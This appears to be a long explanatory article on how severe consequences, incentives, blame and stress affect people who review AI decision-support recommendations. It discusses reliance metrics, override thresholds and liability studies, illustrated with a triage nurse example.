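# How severe consequences affect people who review AI recommendations

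## What reviewing AI advice involves when errors are grave

Hospitals, courts, child protection services and armed forces use decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends a decision. A human reviewer then accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. Lawmakers rely on reviewers to catch the software's mistakes, especially where a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty, health or life. Research findings conflict on whether reviewers do this better or worse when the consequences are severe.

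In a hypothetical case, a triage nurse in an emergency department is deciding how soon a 58-year-old man should see a doctor. He is pale and sweating, which he blames on something he ate, but she suspects a heart attack. Using his age, pulse, temperature and blood pressure, the software rates him as safe to wait two hours. If the rating is wrong and she accepts it, he may die in the waiting room. Accepting a wrong recommendation is called overreliance. If the rating is right and she moves him up anyway, a sicker patient may wait longer for a bed. Rejecting a right recommendation is called underreliance.

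A nurse who reviews software recommendations will disagree with them many times over a shift. How often she overrides them depends partly on her error detection, meaning her ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and partly on her override threshold, which is how likely an error must seem before she rejects a recommendation. If she lowers her threshold, she will catch more errors but also reject more good advice. A count of her overrides is therefore poor evidence of her error detection.

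### Five meanings of "high stakes"

Most people would call the nurse's decision high-stakes, and they could mean any of five things. Outcome severity is how much harm a wrong decision does to the people it affects, in this case the man and whoever else needs the bed. Personal stakes are what the nurse gains or loses by being right or wrong, such as pay, blame or reputation. Accountability is her expectation of having to justify the decision to someone, perhaps a senior doctor at the morning handover. Time pressure is a limit on how long she may take. It doesn't depend on how severe the outcome could be, since a waiting room full of patients with sprained ankles also produces it. Acute stress is the short-term response of body and mind to threat or demand, which researchers measure through cortisol, heart rate or the person's own report.

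Severe consequences, time pressure and stress can easily occur separately. A pathologist who has all afternoon to examine a biopsy may feel calm, even though an error could seriously harm the patient. A quiz contestant's heart can pound when only their own money and pride are at risk. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) list time constraints, task difficulty, workload and stress as separate influences on how much people rely on automation, and they add that such influences can increase or decrease that reliance.

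Experimenters often change several of the five at once. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked online participants to diagnose an imaginary bone disease from pictures of virtual creatures, with advice from an AI system. The raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and an on-screen warning repeated the danger. They also stood to earn a bonus of £4.50, and believed they would start to lose it if their accuracy fell below 90%. The other group read that the disease was mild, and had a promised bonus of £1.50 and an accuracy target of 75%. Any difference in the groups' behaviour could therefore come from the story about the disease, the money or the harder target. Johnson changed personal stakes and an imagined version of outcome severity together, but did not change accountability or time limits.

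No ethics board would let a participant's mistake injure anyone, so experiments use substitutes for serious harm, such as bonuses and countdown clocks. A finding that a bonus makes people more careful is therefore weak evidence about a nurse who fears killing a patient, and a finding about countdown clocks is even weaker evidence.

### The errors, and the tendencies behind them

Overreliance and underreliance describe what happened in a given case, which may result from automation bias, the habit of using automated output in place of one's own checking. Kahn and colleagues divide the results of automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction, as the nurse would if she sent the man to the waiting room because of his score. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a woman in the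 waiting room gets worse, the monitoring software does not flag her, and the nurse does not check on her.

An experiment that attaches a recommendation to every case can record errors of commission, but not errors of omission, such as overlooking the woman in the waiting room. Reviewers can also accept a wrong recommendation without automation bias. The nurse might examine the man thoroughly, find the case hard, and agree with the wrong score based on her own assessment.

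Kahn and colleagues recount a well-known British case, not involving AI, in which faulty accounting software at the Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People accepted the software's figures despite substantial contrary evidence, and found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong. They did so even though a criminal charge is among the gravest consequences an accounting error can have.

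Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm and not from a person. To demonstrate it, researchers must keep the advice the same and change only its apparent source. For example, a nurse who overrides an algorithm's score but would have deferred to the same score from a colleague is showing aversion. Aversion can cause underreliance, but it can also save the patient when the advice is wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks.

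*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats reliance as behaviour that a researcher can observe directly, and trust as an attitude that influences reliance but does not determine it. For example, someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option available. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

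### Judging before and after the advice

A researcher can't tell from final decisions alone whether the advice changed a reviewer's answer. If the nurse and the software both reach the right answer, she may have learned it from the score or known it already. Schemmer and colleagues address this with a procedure from older research on human advisers. The participant judges a case alone, sees the advice, and then judges the case again, so the researcher can see what changed.

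Only cases of initial disagreement enter the two measures that they build on this design. Where person and AI agree from the start and stay there, nobody can say which of them the person relied on. Relative AI reliance takes the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right, and gives the share that the person corrected:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{person first wrong, AI right, final answer right}}{\text{person first wrong, AI right}}$$

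Relative self-reliance takes the cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong, and gives the share in which the person held on to the right answer:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{person first right, AI wrong, final answer right}}{\text{person first right, AI wrong}}$$

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose the nurse sorts 40 patients into urgent and not urgent, before and after seeing the score:

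| Nurse's first judgement | AI score | Patients | Right after seeing the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 22 | 22 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 3 out of 6, or 50%. She got 28 patients right alone, and the software alone got 30. Together they got 31, which just meets Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance, that the pair must outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

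On a second imagined night, which is more frightening but has the same mix of patients, she accepts all 8 of the right corrections but keeps only 1 of her 6 right answers against wrong advice. Her relative AI reliance rises to 100% and her relative self-reliance drops to 17%, but her final score is again 31 out of 40. A study that recorded only accuracy would show no effect, even though she had become much readier to defer. If the extra mistakes she made by following wrong advice involved patients like the man with the supposed indigestion, the second night was far worse, but neither measure would show this because neither weighs an error by the harm it does.

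Adding the two numbers gives a rough test of whether a reviewer can detect errors. If she changes her mind in the same share of disagreements whether the advice is good or bad, the sum is 100%. For example, a reviewer who always gives way scores 100% and 0%. Only a sum above 100% suggests that she can tell good advice from bad. The nurse's sum is 125% on the first night and 117% on the second.

Schemmer and colleagues had 199 online participants decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw the advice without any explanation had a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 72%. Schemmer and colleagues read the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of disagreements when it was right and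 about 28% when it was wrong, so they may mostly have been sticking with their first answers. A second group also saw highlights on the words that had driven the AI's verdict. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at about 39%, and their relative self-reliance was almost the same, which suggests they were slightly better at telling right advice from wrong.

A drawback of this design is that people who must commit to an answer before seeing the advice have already done some checking of their own, and automation bias consists largely of skipping that step. A nurse who finds the score on her screen when the patient walks in sees it before she has done any checking. Johnson reduced the problem by using two separate rounds, in which participants diagnosed all the images alone and then saw the same images in a different order with the AI's advice. This adds some noise, because people will occasionally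 change an answer between rounds for reasons unrelated to the AI.

Readers who compare studies also need to check which cases each one counts. Johnson defines overreliance as the share of wrong final answers among all cases where the AI was wrong. On the nurse's first night, that includes the 4 patients whom she and the software both misjudged from the start, so her overreliance is 7 out of 10. Schemmer and colleagues would leave those 4 out and get 3 out of 6. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three such labelling schemes, which differ on this kind of case. Researchers have not settled on one scheme. In a review of measures, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 13 studies used overreliance, 8 used underreliance, 10 used relative AI reliance and 9 used relative self-reliance. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision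 Making* (2024) also uses both relative measures.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that, across 106 experiments, people and AI together did on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 better than people alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of that work, also found that they did worse than the better of the two (by 0.35) but better than people alone (by 0.53).

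One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues single out suggests why the results vary so much. The task changed, while the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy of 73% stayed the same. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. If so, reviewers who lack the skill to judge a case will catch few of the AI's errors, which leaves little error detection for pressure to improve or impair.

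### The legal role of human review

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, as amended to July 2026, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the article sets no error rate that they have to meet. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

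Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Some scholars doubt that such requirements achieve much. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, argue that overseeing medical AI requires real competence and independence, not just the formal presence of a human. The legal analysis in *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for focusing on providers and therefore doing too little about design and context as causes of the bias. Time pressure and fear of blame are part of that context, and the hospital or court has more control over them than the company that wrote the software.

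The European duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems in fields such as law enforcement, employment and credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the date that applies to them are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

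## Why higher stakes could improve, worsen or shift judgement

The AI Act requires human oversight where errors can do the most harm, but the prospect of severe harm could affect the overseer's judgement. It could change how sure the triage nurse needs to be before she overrides the software. It could make her check the software's advice more carefully. It could also make her fear blame and pick whichever option would be easier to defend at an inquiry. These possibilities lead to different predictions about overreliance and underreliance. All three assume that she can still think clearly, which stress or vivid detail may prevent.

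### How sure to be before overriding

Suppose the nurse believes there is a probability P that the pale man's score is wrong. Call the loss from following wrong advice Cf and the loss from overriding right advice Co. If she accepts the score, her expected loss is P × Cf. If she overrides it, her expected loss is (1 − P) × Co. Overriding does less expected harm when

$$P > \frac{C_o}{C_o + C_f}$$

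The fraction on the right is the ideal override threshold. Medicine has an equivalent rule for treatment, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces to Pauker and Kassirer. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing B with Cf and H with Co gives the nurse's threshold. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same rule to whether a donor kidney should stay in the normal sequence of offers. If the loss is 1 for wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence and 0.5 for wrongly taking it out, the system should keep it in only when the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

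The threshold for overriding depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If making the man wait wrongly is nine times as bad as moving him up needlessly, the nurse should override whenever she thinks the chance of an error is above 1 in 10. If both losses become ten times larger, the threshold is 10/(10 + 90), which is still 1 in 10. An officer reviewing a recommended air strike might fear killing civilians by following wrong advice and leaving soldiers under fire by overriding right advice. If he considers those losses equal, his threshold is 50%, the same as for a trivial choice between two equal losses.

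The ratio also depends on what the software recommends. When it rates a patient as urgent, following wrong advice wastes a bed, but overriding right advice may kill someone, so the nurse might need to be as much as 90% sure the advice is wrong before overriding it. More severe outcomes should make her quicker to override "safe to wait" and slower to override "urgent". A study that pooled both kinds of recommendation might find no change in how often she overrides.

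### Why accuracy can fall when judgement has not

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say yes. *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* applies it to doctors deciding whether to transfer injured patients. A doctor may transfer too few patients because they have trouble telling serious injuries from minor ones, or because they require a very severe injury before transferring anyone. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

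Suppose the nurse reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Each one leaves her with some level of suspicion, x. Her suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which centres on 0 when the software is right and on 1 when it is wrong. The distance between the two centres, written d′, measures her error detection. Here d′ is 1, so she has some ability to spot errors, but many right recommendations look more suspicious to her than many wrong ones. The odds that a given recommendation is wrong are

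$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{100}{900} \times e^{\,x - 1/2}$$

With equal losses, she should override when P exceeds 50%, which takes a suspicion of about 2.7. If the loss from following wrong advice is nine times the loss from overriding right advice, the threshold is 10% and a suspicion of 0.5 is enough. Both columns of the table use a loss of 1 for a wrong override and 9 for a missed error, to show what would happen if she kept the old threshold after the losses changed.

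| | Threshold for equal losses (50%) | Threshold for nine-to-one losses (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 4 or 5 | 69 |
| Right recommendations overridden, out of 900 | 3 | 278 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 69% |
| Total loss at nine to one | 863 | 555 |

Lower accuracy under high stakes need not mean worse judgement. When accepting a wrong recommendation and overriding a right one cause equal losses, the ideal reviewer hardly ever intervenes, because nine recommendations in ten are right and a moderate suspicion is usually a false alarm. Her accuracy is then barely better than if she had accepted everything. When accepting a wrong recommendation causes nine times as much loss as overriding a right one, she overrides 347 recommendations, and about four in five of those overrides are mistakes. Her accuracy falls by 21 percentage points, but the total loss is more than a third lower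 than if she had kept her old threshold for intervening.

The nurse's d′ is 1 in both columns, so her ability to detect errors has not changed. However, the rough test from the previous section, which adds the share of right advice accepted to the share of wrong advice rejected, would give 104% at the first threshold and 138% at the second. Researchers have to estimate d′ from both error rates to separate ability from readiness, but many do not. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), evaluations of AI assistance often report accuracy and agreement with the AI, and those figures can hide a shift in how much evidence people want before they decide.

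The best threshold also depends on how accurate the software is. In the signal detection model of *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral stance works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and leaning towards accepting advice helps when the AI is more accurate. A reviewer who overestimates how often the software fails will override it too often even if she sets her threshold correctly.

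All of this describes an ideal reviewer. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the thresholds calculated in their field have typically looked implausibly different from those doctors use. They suggest several reasons, including that the original model left out how decision-makers value benefits and harms, and that people often depart from the theory of rational choice behind it. When errors become more harmful, real reviewers might lower their thresholds too little or far too much.

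### Whether checking is worth the effort

The nurse can also improve her evidence, by repeating the blood pressure reading, questioning the man again or asking for a heart tracing. Each check takes time and concentration. From her point of view it pays when

$$P(\text{AI wrong}) \times P(\text{error found if checked}) \times \text{loss avoided} > \text{cost of checking}$$

For example, suppose an insurer docks a claims reviewer £10 for every wrong recommendation she lets through. She catches half of the errors when she checks, and she values the effort of a check at 20p. If the software is wrong on 1 claim in 10, a check saves her 50p on average, so she checks. If it is wrong on 1 in 100, a check saves her only 5p, so she accepts the recommendation without checking. The insurer would have to raise the penalty above £40 to get her to check again.

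The absolute size of the loss matters for checking, though not for the threshold. If losses increase tenfold and checking takes no more effort, more checks become worthwhile, and overreliance should fall. Underreliance may fall too, since a good check also reassures the reviewer about sound advice. If extra checking raised the nurse's d′ from 1 to 2 at nine-to-one losses, she would catch 84 errors instead of 69 and wrongly override 143 recommendations instead of 278. A fall in both kinds of error indicates better detection, because a change of threshold alone reduces one kind while increasing the other.

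A reviewer weighs only the losses she cares about. A patient's death counts if she dreads causing it or expects to be held responsible for it. An official who approves benefit decisions for strangers, and never learns what happened to them, may treat a ruinous error as a small one.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose to overrely on AI when checking its answers doesn't seem worth the effort. They point out that people rarely send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss. In their maze experiments, higher pay for right answers reduced overreliance. Explanations from the AI also reduced it, but only where they made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided.

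Some checks also take much more effort than others. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a quick look catches obvious errors, but subtler ones require recalculation, outside sources or an expert's opinion. A worker who finds an error must also redo the task. If the nurse has no heart-tracing machine and no colleague to ask, P(error found if checked) may be close to zero, and greater danger to the patient gives her little more reason to look again.

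A reviewer's belief about how likely the AI is to be wrong may be mistaken. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) concerns how workers who misjudge an AI's capability allocate their effort badly, which can determine whether a better AI improves joint results. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI made confident predictions. That is sensible if confident predictions are usually right, but it means confident errors get little scrutiny. Although participants checked confident predictions less, they still gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overrated their own information.

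### Why rarer errors make vigilance expensive

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI system becomes more reliable, its reviewers spend more of their effort checking output that is already correct, and an organisation must pay them more to stay vigilant. The organisation may then rationally delay adopting the system, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) earlier described a similar conflict between using a better AI and motivating a person to learn about the decision.

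Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the argument. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. A worker who puts in effort e finds and corrects an error with probability q(e), so the final answer is right with probability

$$1 - p\,(1 - q(e))$$

Suppose an employer pays R for each right answer. Extra effort helps only in the fraction p of cases where the AI is wrong, so the worker keeps increasing effort until R × p × q′(e), the extra pay it brings, equals its extra cost. Yin and colleagues illustrate their model with q(e) = e and an effort cost of e²/2, and with those choices the worker's effort is simply R × p. An employer who wants workers to catch half of the AI's errors must therefore set R at 0.5/p:

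| AI error rate | Reward per right answer needed to catch half of the errors |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 |

Yin and colleagues prove that when payments depend on accuracy in this simple way and workers are indifferent to risk, the necessary pay grows at least as fast as 1/p. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case. More elaborate schemes, such as bonuses for overall accuracy or for agreeing with other reviewers, may slow the growth, but the necessary pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

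Yin and colleagues propose planting tasks on which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and paying a bonus for correcting them. If 1 task in 20 is planted and the bonus is 10, the worker in the illustration again catches half of the AI's errors. The bonuses cost the employer an average of 0.25 per task, however rare the AI's real errors are. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted tasks. A hospital could not safely attach false advice to a patient awaiting treatment, but it could use old cases in which the software had been wrong, as Yin and colleagues also suggest.

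Grave consequences can counteract this loss of vigilance. If errors become ten times rarer but each one matters ten times more to the nurse, the value of a check stays the same. Whether professional conscience has this effect in practice is an empirical question, and Wharton's summary advises managers not to count on it. The model also assumes that workers never replace a right answer with a wrong one, so it explains overreliance but not underreliance, which may be the more common mistake among frightened reviewers.

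### Choosing what is easiest to defend

A reviewer who fears blame may be weighing her own losses instead of the patient's. Her threshold for overriding the AI then depends on how much blame she expects for overriding right advice, compared with following wrong advice. If colleagues and courts forgive those who followed the software, she will follow it to protect herself, but if they would treat following it as negligent, she will reject its advice more often than is good for patients.

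*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who has some confidence in her own answer and can switch to the AI's. To be right as often as possible, she should switch whenever the AI is more likely to be right. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and her employer can see when she relies on it and thinks less of her for doing so. If she minds that as much as losing 10 percentage points of accuracy, she will keep her own answer when she is 75% sure of it, even though the AI's is more likely to be right. If her employer instead rewards reliance by the same amount, she will switch even when she is 85% sure of her own answer.

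Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of which choice is easier to defend. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. When the AI recommended the standard dose, they gave doctors who accepted it 5.77 and doctors who rejected it 3.87. When it recommended the unusual dose, the ratings were much closer, at 5.09 for accepting and 4.55 for rejecting.

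Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and added German participants. Americans again preferred doctors who accepted standard advice to those who rejected it, but by a smaller margin, 5.45 to 4.74. Among 248 German physicians, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint in such cases, the ratings were 6.03 for accepting standard advice and 5.31 for rejecting it. When the advice was unusual, accepting or rejecting it made no meaningful difference in any group. Doctors who want to protect themselves therefore have a reason to accept standard recommendations, even wrong ones, but rejecting an unusual recommendation gives them no comparable protection.

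In radiology, jurors' reactions depended on whether the AI had found what the radiologist missed. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In a case about a brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. This gives radiologists a reason to act on every AI alarm, including false ones. However, both of the study's cases involved a missed abnormality, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who acted on a false alarm that led to needless surgery.

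These ratings come from people judging a doctor after something had gone wrong. Tobia and colleagues point out that the risk of liability also depends on how likely harm is, so a doctor who is extremely confident that the advice is wrong may still be safer rejecting it. Doctors may also not know how jurors would react. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the law offers them little certainty, since a clinician could be liable for following wrong advice or for ignoring right advice. In a September 2026 opinion article that the review cites, Sokol reports the first negligence claims against England's health service to name AI as a possible factor.

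### Sharing blame, doing nothing and playing safe

People often feel less responsible for a decision when they share it with others, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. According to *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, a doctor who has recorded her colleagues' agreement with a diagnosis can better defend herself against regret and malpractice charges. If software can take the place of an agreeing colleague, reviewers would probably rely on it most when they most fear being wrong. Relief from guilt may matter as much as legal protection. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes delegation as one way people cope with decisions where every option involves a serious wrong.

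Using the software as protection from blame also weakens the nurse's reason to check it. If she expects no blame for an error that the software also made, checking has almost no value to her unless she is also concerned for the patient.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from doing nothing less harshly than the same harm from acting. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, participants rated omissions as less wrong than actions for eleven of twelve kinds of offence. They gave an average of about 15 months in prison for euthanasia by action and 10 months for euthanasia by omission. People may exploit this leniency. In an experiment by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, described in *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, people were more likely to pick a selfish option that required no action if someone could punish them. But that paper's own experiment found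 no omission effect on choices.

The effect of omission bias depends on whether the reviewer must act to follow the recommendation. If the man's score takes effect unless the nurse changes it, accepting it means doing nothing, and omission bias favours overreliance. If the software recommends emergency surgery, the surgeon must act to follow it, and the bias favours underreliance. Omission bias is different from automation's errors of omission.

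Defensive decisions protect the person who makes them more than the person they affect, and in medicine they often involve doing more. *Understanding clinical and non-clinical decisions under uncertainty* uses scenarios in which doctors could order a test or procedure although experts considered doing nothing acceptable. A defensive nurse would move the pale man up whatever his score, because his death in the waiting room would be easy to trace to her, while harm to a patient who waited 20 minutes longer would not be. Fear of blame pushes her towards action and omission bias pushes her against it, so predicting her decision requires specifying which error other people would notice and punish.

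The effect of having to justify a decision may also depend on whether reviewers commit to an answer before they see the advice. According to *Making better decisions in groups*, people who expect to justify themselves may move towards the majority view, but those who have already committed to a position often spend their effort defending it. A nurse who sees the score first might adopt it as the answer that others expect, but if she had already written down her own judgement, she might defend that instead. Experiments that ask for a first answer before showing the advice could therefore make accountable reviewers look more stubborn than they would be at work.

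### What each account predicts

The table treats overreliance as a share of wrong recommendations and underreliance as a share of right ones.

| Account | What changes | Overreliance | Underreliance | Error detection (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Both losses grow in proportion | Same | Same | Same |
| Threshold | Following wrong advice becomes relatively worse | Falls | Rises | Same |
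| Threshold | Overriding right advice becomes relatively worse | Rises | Falls | Same |
| Effort | The reviewer has more to lose, and checking costs the same | Falls | Falls if checks also confirm right advice | Improves |
| Effort | AI errors become rarer, and nothing else changes | Rises | No clear prediction | Worsens |
| Responsibility | Accepting becomes easier to defend | Rises | Falls | Same, or worsens if checking stops |
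| Responsibility | Overriding becomes easier to defend | Falls | Rises | Same, or worsens if checking stops |

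## Pressure, stress and vivid harm in decisions made without AI

The effort account predicts that the triage nurse will catch more of the software's errors when more is at stake, because she will check harder. This holds only if checking harder improves her judgement. Most of the evidence on this comes from people who made decisions without AI advice. Economists have raised people's personal stakes with large payments, psychologists have put people under acute stress, and researchers who study courts have compared decisions that followed crime news with decisions that did not.

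### Very large rewards

In late 2002, 87 people in a rural Indian town played six games for money. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2005), in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, randomly assigned each player a maximum reward of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. Average spending in rural India was 495 rupees per person per month, so the largest prize for a single game equalled about three and a half weeks' spending. Players received the full amount for a "very good" performance, half for a "good" one and nothing below that. The games included fitting nine metal quarter circles into a frame, repeating a sequence of coloured lights, recalling the last three digits of a list that stopped without warning, and throwing balls at a target.

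| Maximum reward per game | Share of possible earnings won | Share of games with a "very good" performance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rupees | 35.4% | 25.6% |
| 40 rupees | 36.7% | 22.2% |
| 400 rupees | 19.5% | 6.3% |

A quarter of the low-reward players packed the frame within the two minutes required for full pay, but nobody in the high-reward group did. The pattern was less clear in other games. With about 29 people in each group, the high-reward players' lower earnings were statistically significant in only three of the six games.

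Ariely and colleagues then tested 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who could earn up to $30 or up to $300 on each of two four-minute tasks. The larger reward made students faster at pressing two keys in alternation but worse at searching a grid of 12 numbers for the two that added up to 10. In a third experiment, 39 people in Chicago solved anagrams for 33 cents each. On average, they solved 1.16 out of 3 when they worked privately and 0.67 when they stood in front of the group. The pay was the same in both conditions, so the audience probably caused the difference. Being watched is more like being held accountable than being offered a bonus, although the participants didn't have to justify their answers.

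Uri Gneezy, who worked on those experiments, later helped run a much larger one in Nairobi. For *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 university students problems that people tend to get wrong in predictable ways. After two unpaid questions, each student answered two more for a possible bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30 or $130. The students' median monthly income was 12,000 shillings. Enke and colleagues randomised the bonus by session so that students would not compare their pay with their neighbours'.

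Some of the problems had a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. In the base-rate problems, students judged how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have cancer, given that few women of her age have it. In the card problems, they chose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule held.

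| Problem | Average time, small bonus | Average time, large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answer | 157 seconds | 213 seconds | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, given as probabilities | 303 seconds | 445 seconds | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, given as counts with a diagram | 369 seconds | 560 seconds | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, abstract rule | 175 seconds | 227 seconds | 19% | 14% |
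| Cards, rule about drinking age | 106 seconds | 135 seconds | 59% | 62% |

The large bonus clearly made students try harder, as they took 39% longer across all tasks. But their accuracy showed a statistically significant gain only on the problems with a tempting wrong answer. A sixth task tested anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate, which was as strong with the large bonus as with the small one.

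Enke and colleagues ruled out improvements of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the two abstract problems, but they could not rule out gains of 14 to 18 points on the more familiar versions. They suggest that extra effort helps people to distrust a first impression but does not give them a method they lack. Being more careful might therefore help a nurse who nearly accepts a score because it looks plausible, but a nurse who does not know that a man's stomach pain can be a sign of a heart attack would probably take longer to reach the same wrong answer.

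Enke and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly researchers in experimental economics, to forecast the results. On average, the forecasters overestimated the effect of money, predicting that performance would rise by about 25% between the small and the large bonus.

Very large rewards damaged performance in India but left it mostly unchanged in Nairobi. Time pressure is one possible reason. The students in Nairobi had up to 100 minutes for the whole session, and none used it all. The MIT students had four minutes per task, and the Indian players had to finish the packing puzzle against a clock. The two studies also used different kinds of task and very different participants. The Indian players averaged 5.6 years of schooling, and a quarter had none. Neither study varied the time limit along with the reward, so they can't show whether a countdown makes high stakes harmful.

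### When paying for accuracy helps

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared people at different levels of pay. The most common result was no change in average performance. Camerer and Hogarth call the review informal, since they included many studies simply because they knew of them, and they counted significant and non-significant results instead of pooling the effects. Counting this way can miss a small benefit that appears in many studies.

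Paying people for performance helped mostly on tasks where diligence was enough to do well. In one of the reviewed studies, people who earned money for each correct item recalled 12.0 out of 28 accounting controls, compared with 9.8 for people on a flat fee. On an easier test, where they picked the controls out of a list, the two groups scored 16.3 and 15.8. Camerer and Hogarth also describe a more thorough review by Bonner, Young and Hastie, which found that incentives often improved performance in clerical work and in detection tasks such as spotting typing errors, but essentially never in problem-solving.

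Those findings suggest that stakes could affect two kinds of AI review differently. Checking an AI system's transcript against the original recording is similar to spotting typing errors, so a bonus may well help a clerk catch more mistakes. A judge who asks whether a risk score suits an unusual defendant is solving a problem, and wanting the right answer more may not help much.

Raising pay from nothing to a modest amount changed behaviour more often than raising a modest amount further. Larger payments often made people's answers less scattered, even when the average stayed the same. Camerer and Hogarth wrote that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives". The Nairobi experiment, two decades later, used far larger sums than most of the studies they reviewed, but its results fit that statement.

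### Acute stress

Money can motivate people without frightening them, so psychologists study fear and strain more directly by inducing acute stress in the laboratory. In a cold pressor test, participants hold a hand in ice-cold water, and in the socially evaluated version someone watches them. In a singing test, participants learn that they will have to sing in front of other people. Researchers then check that the procedure caused stress, for instance by measuring cortisol.

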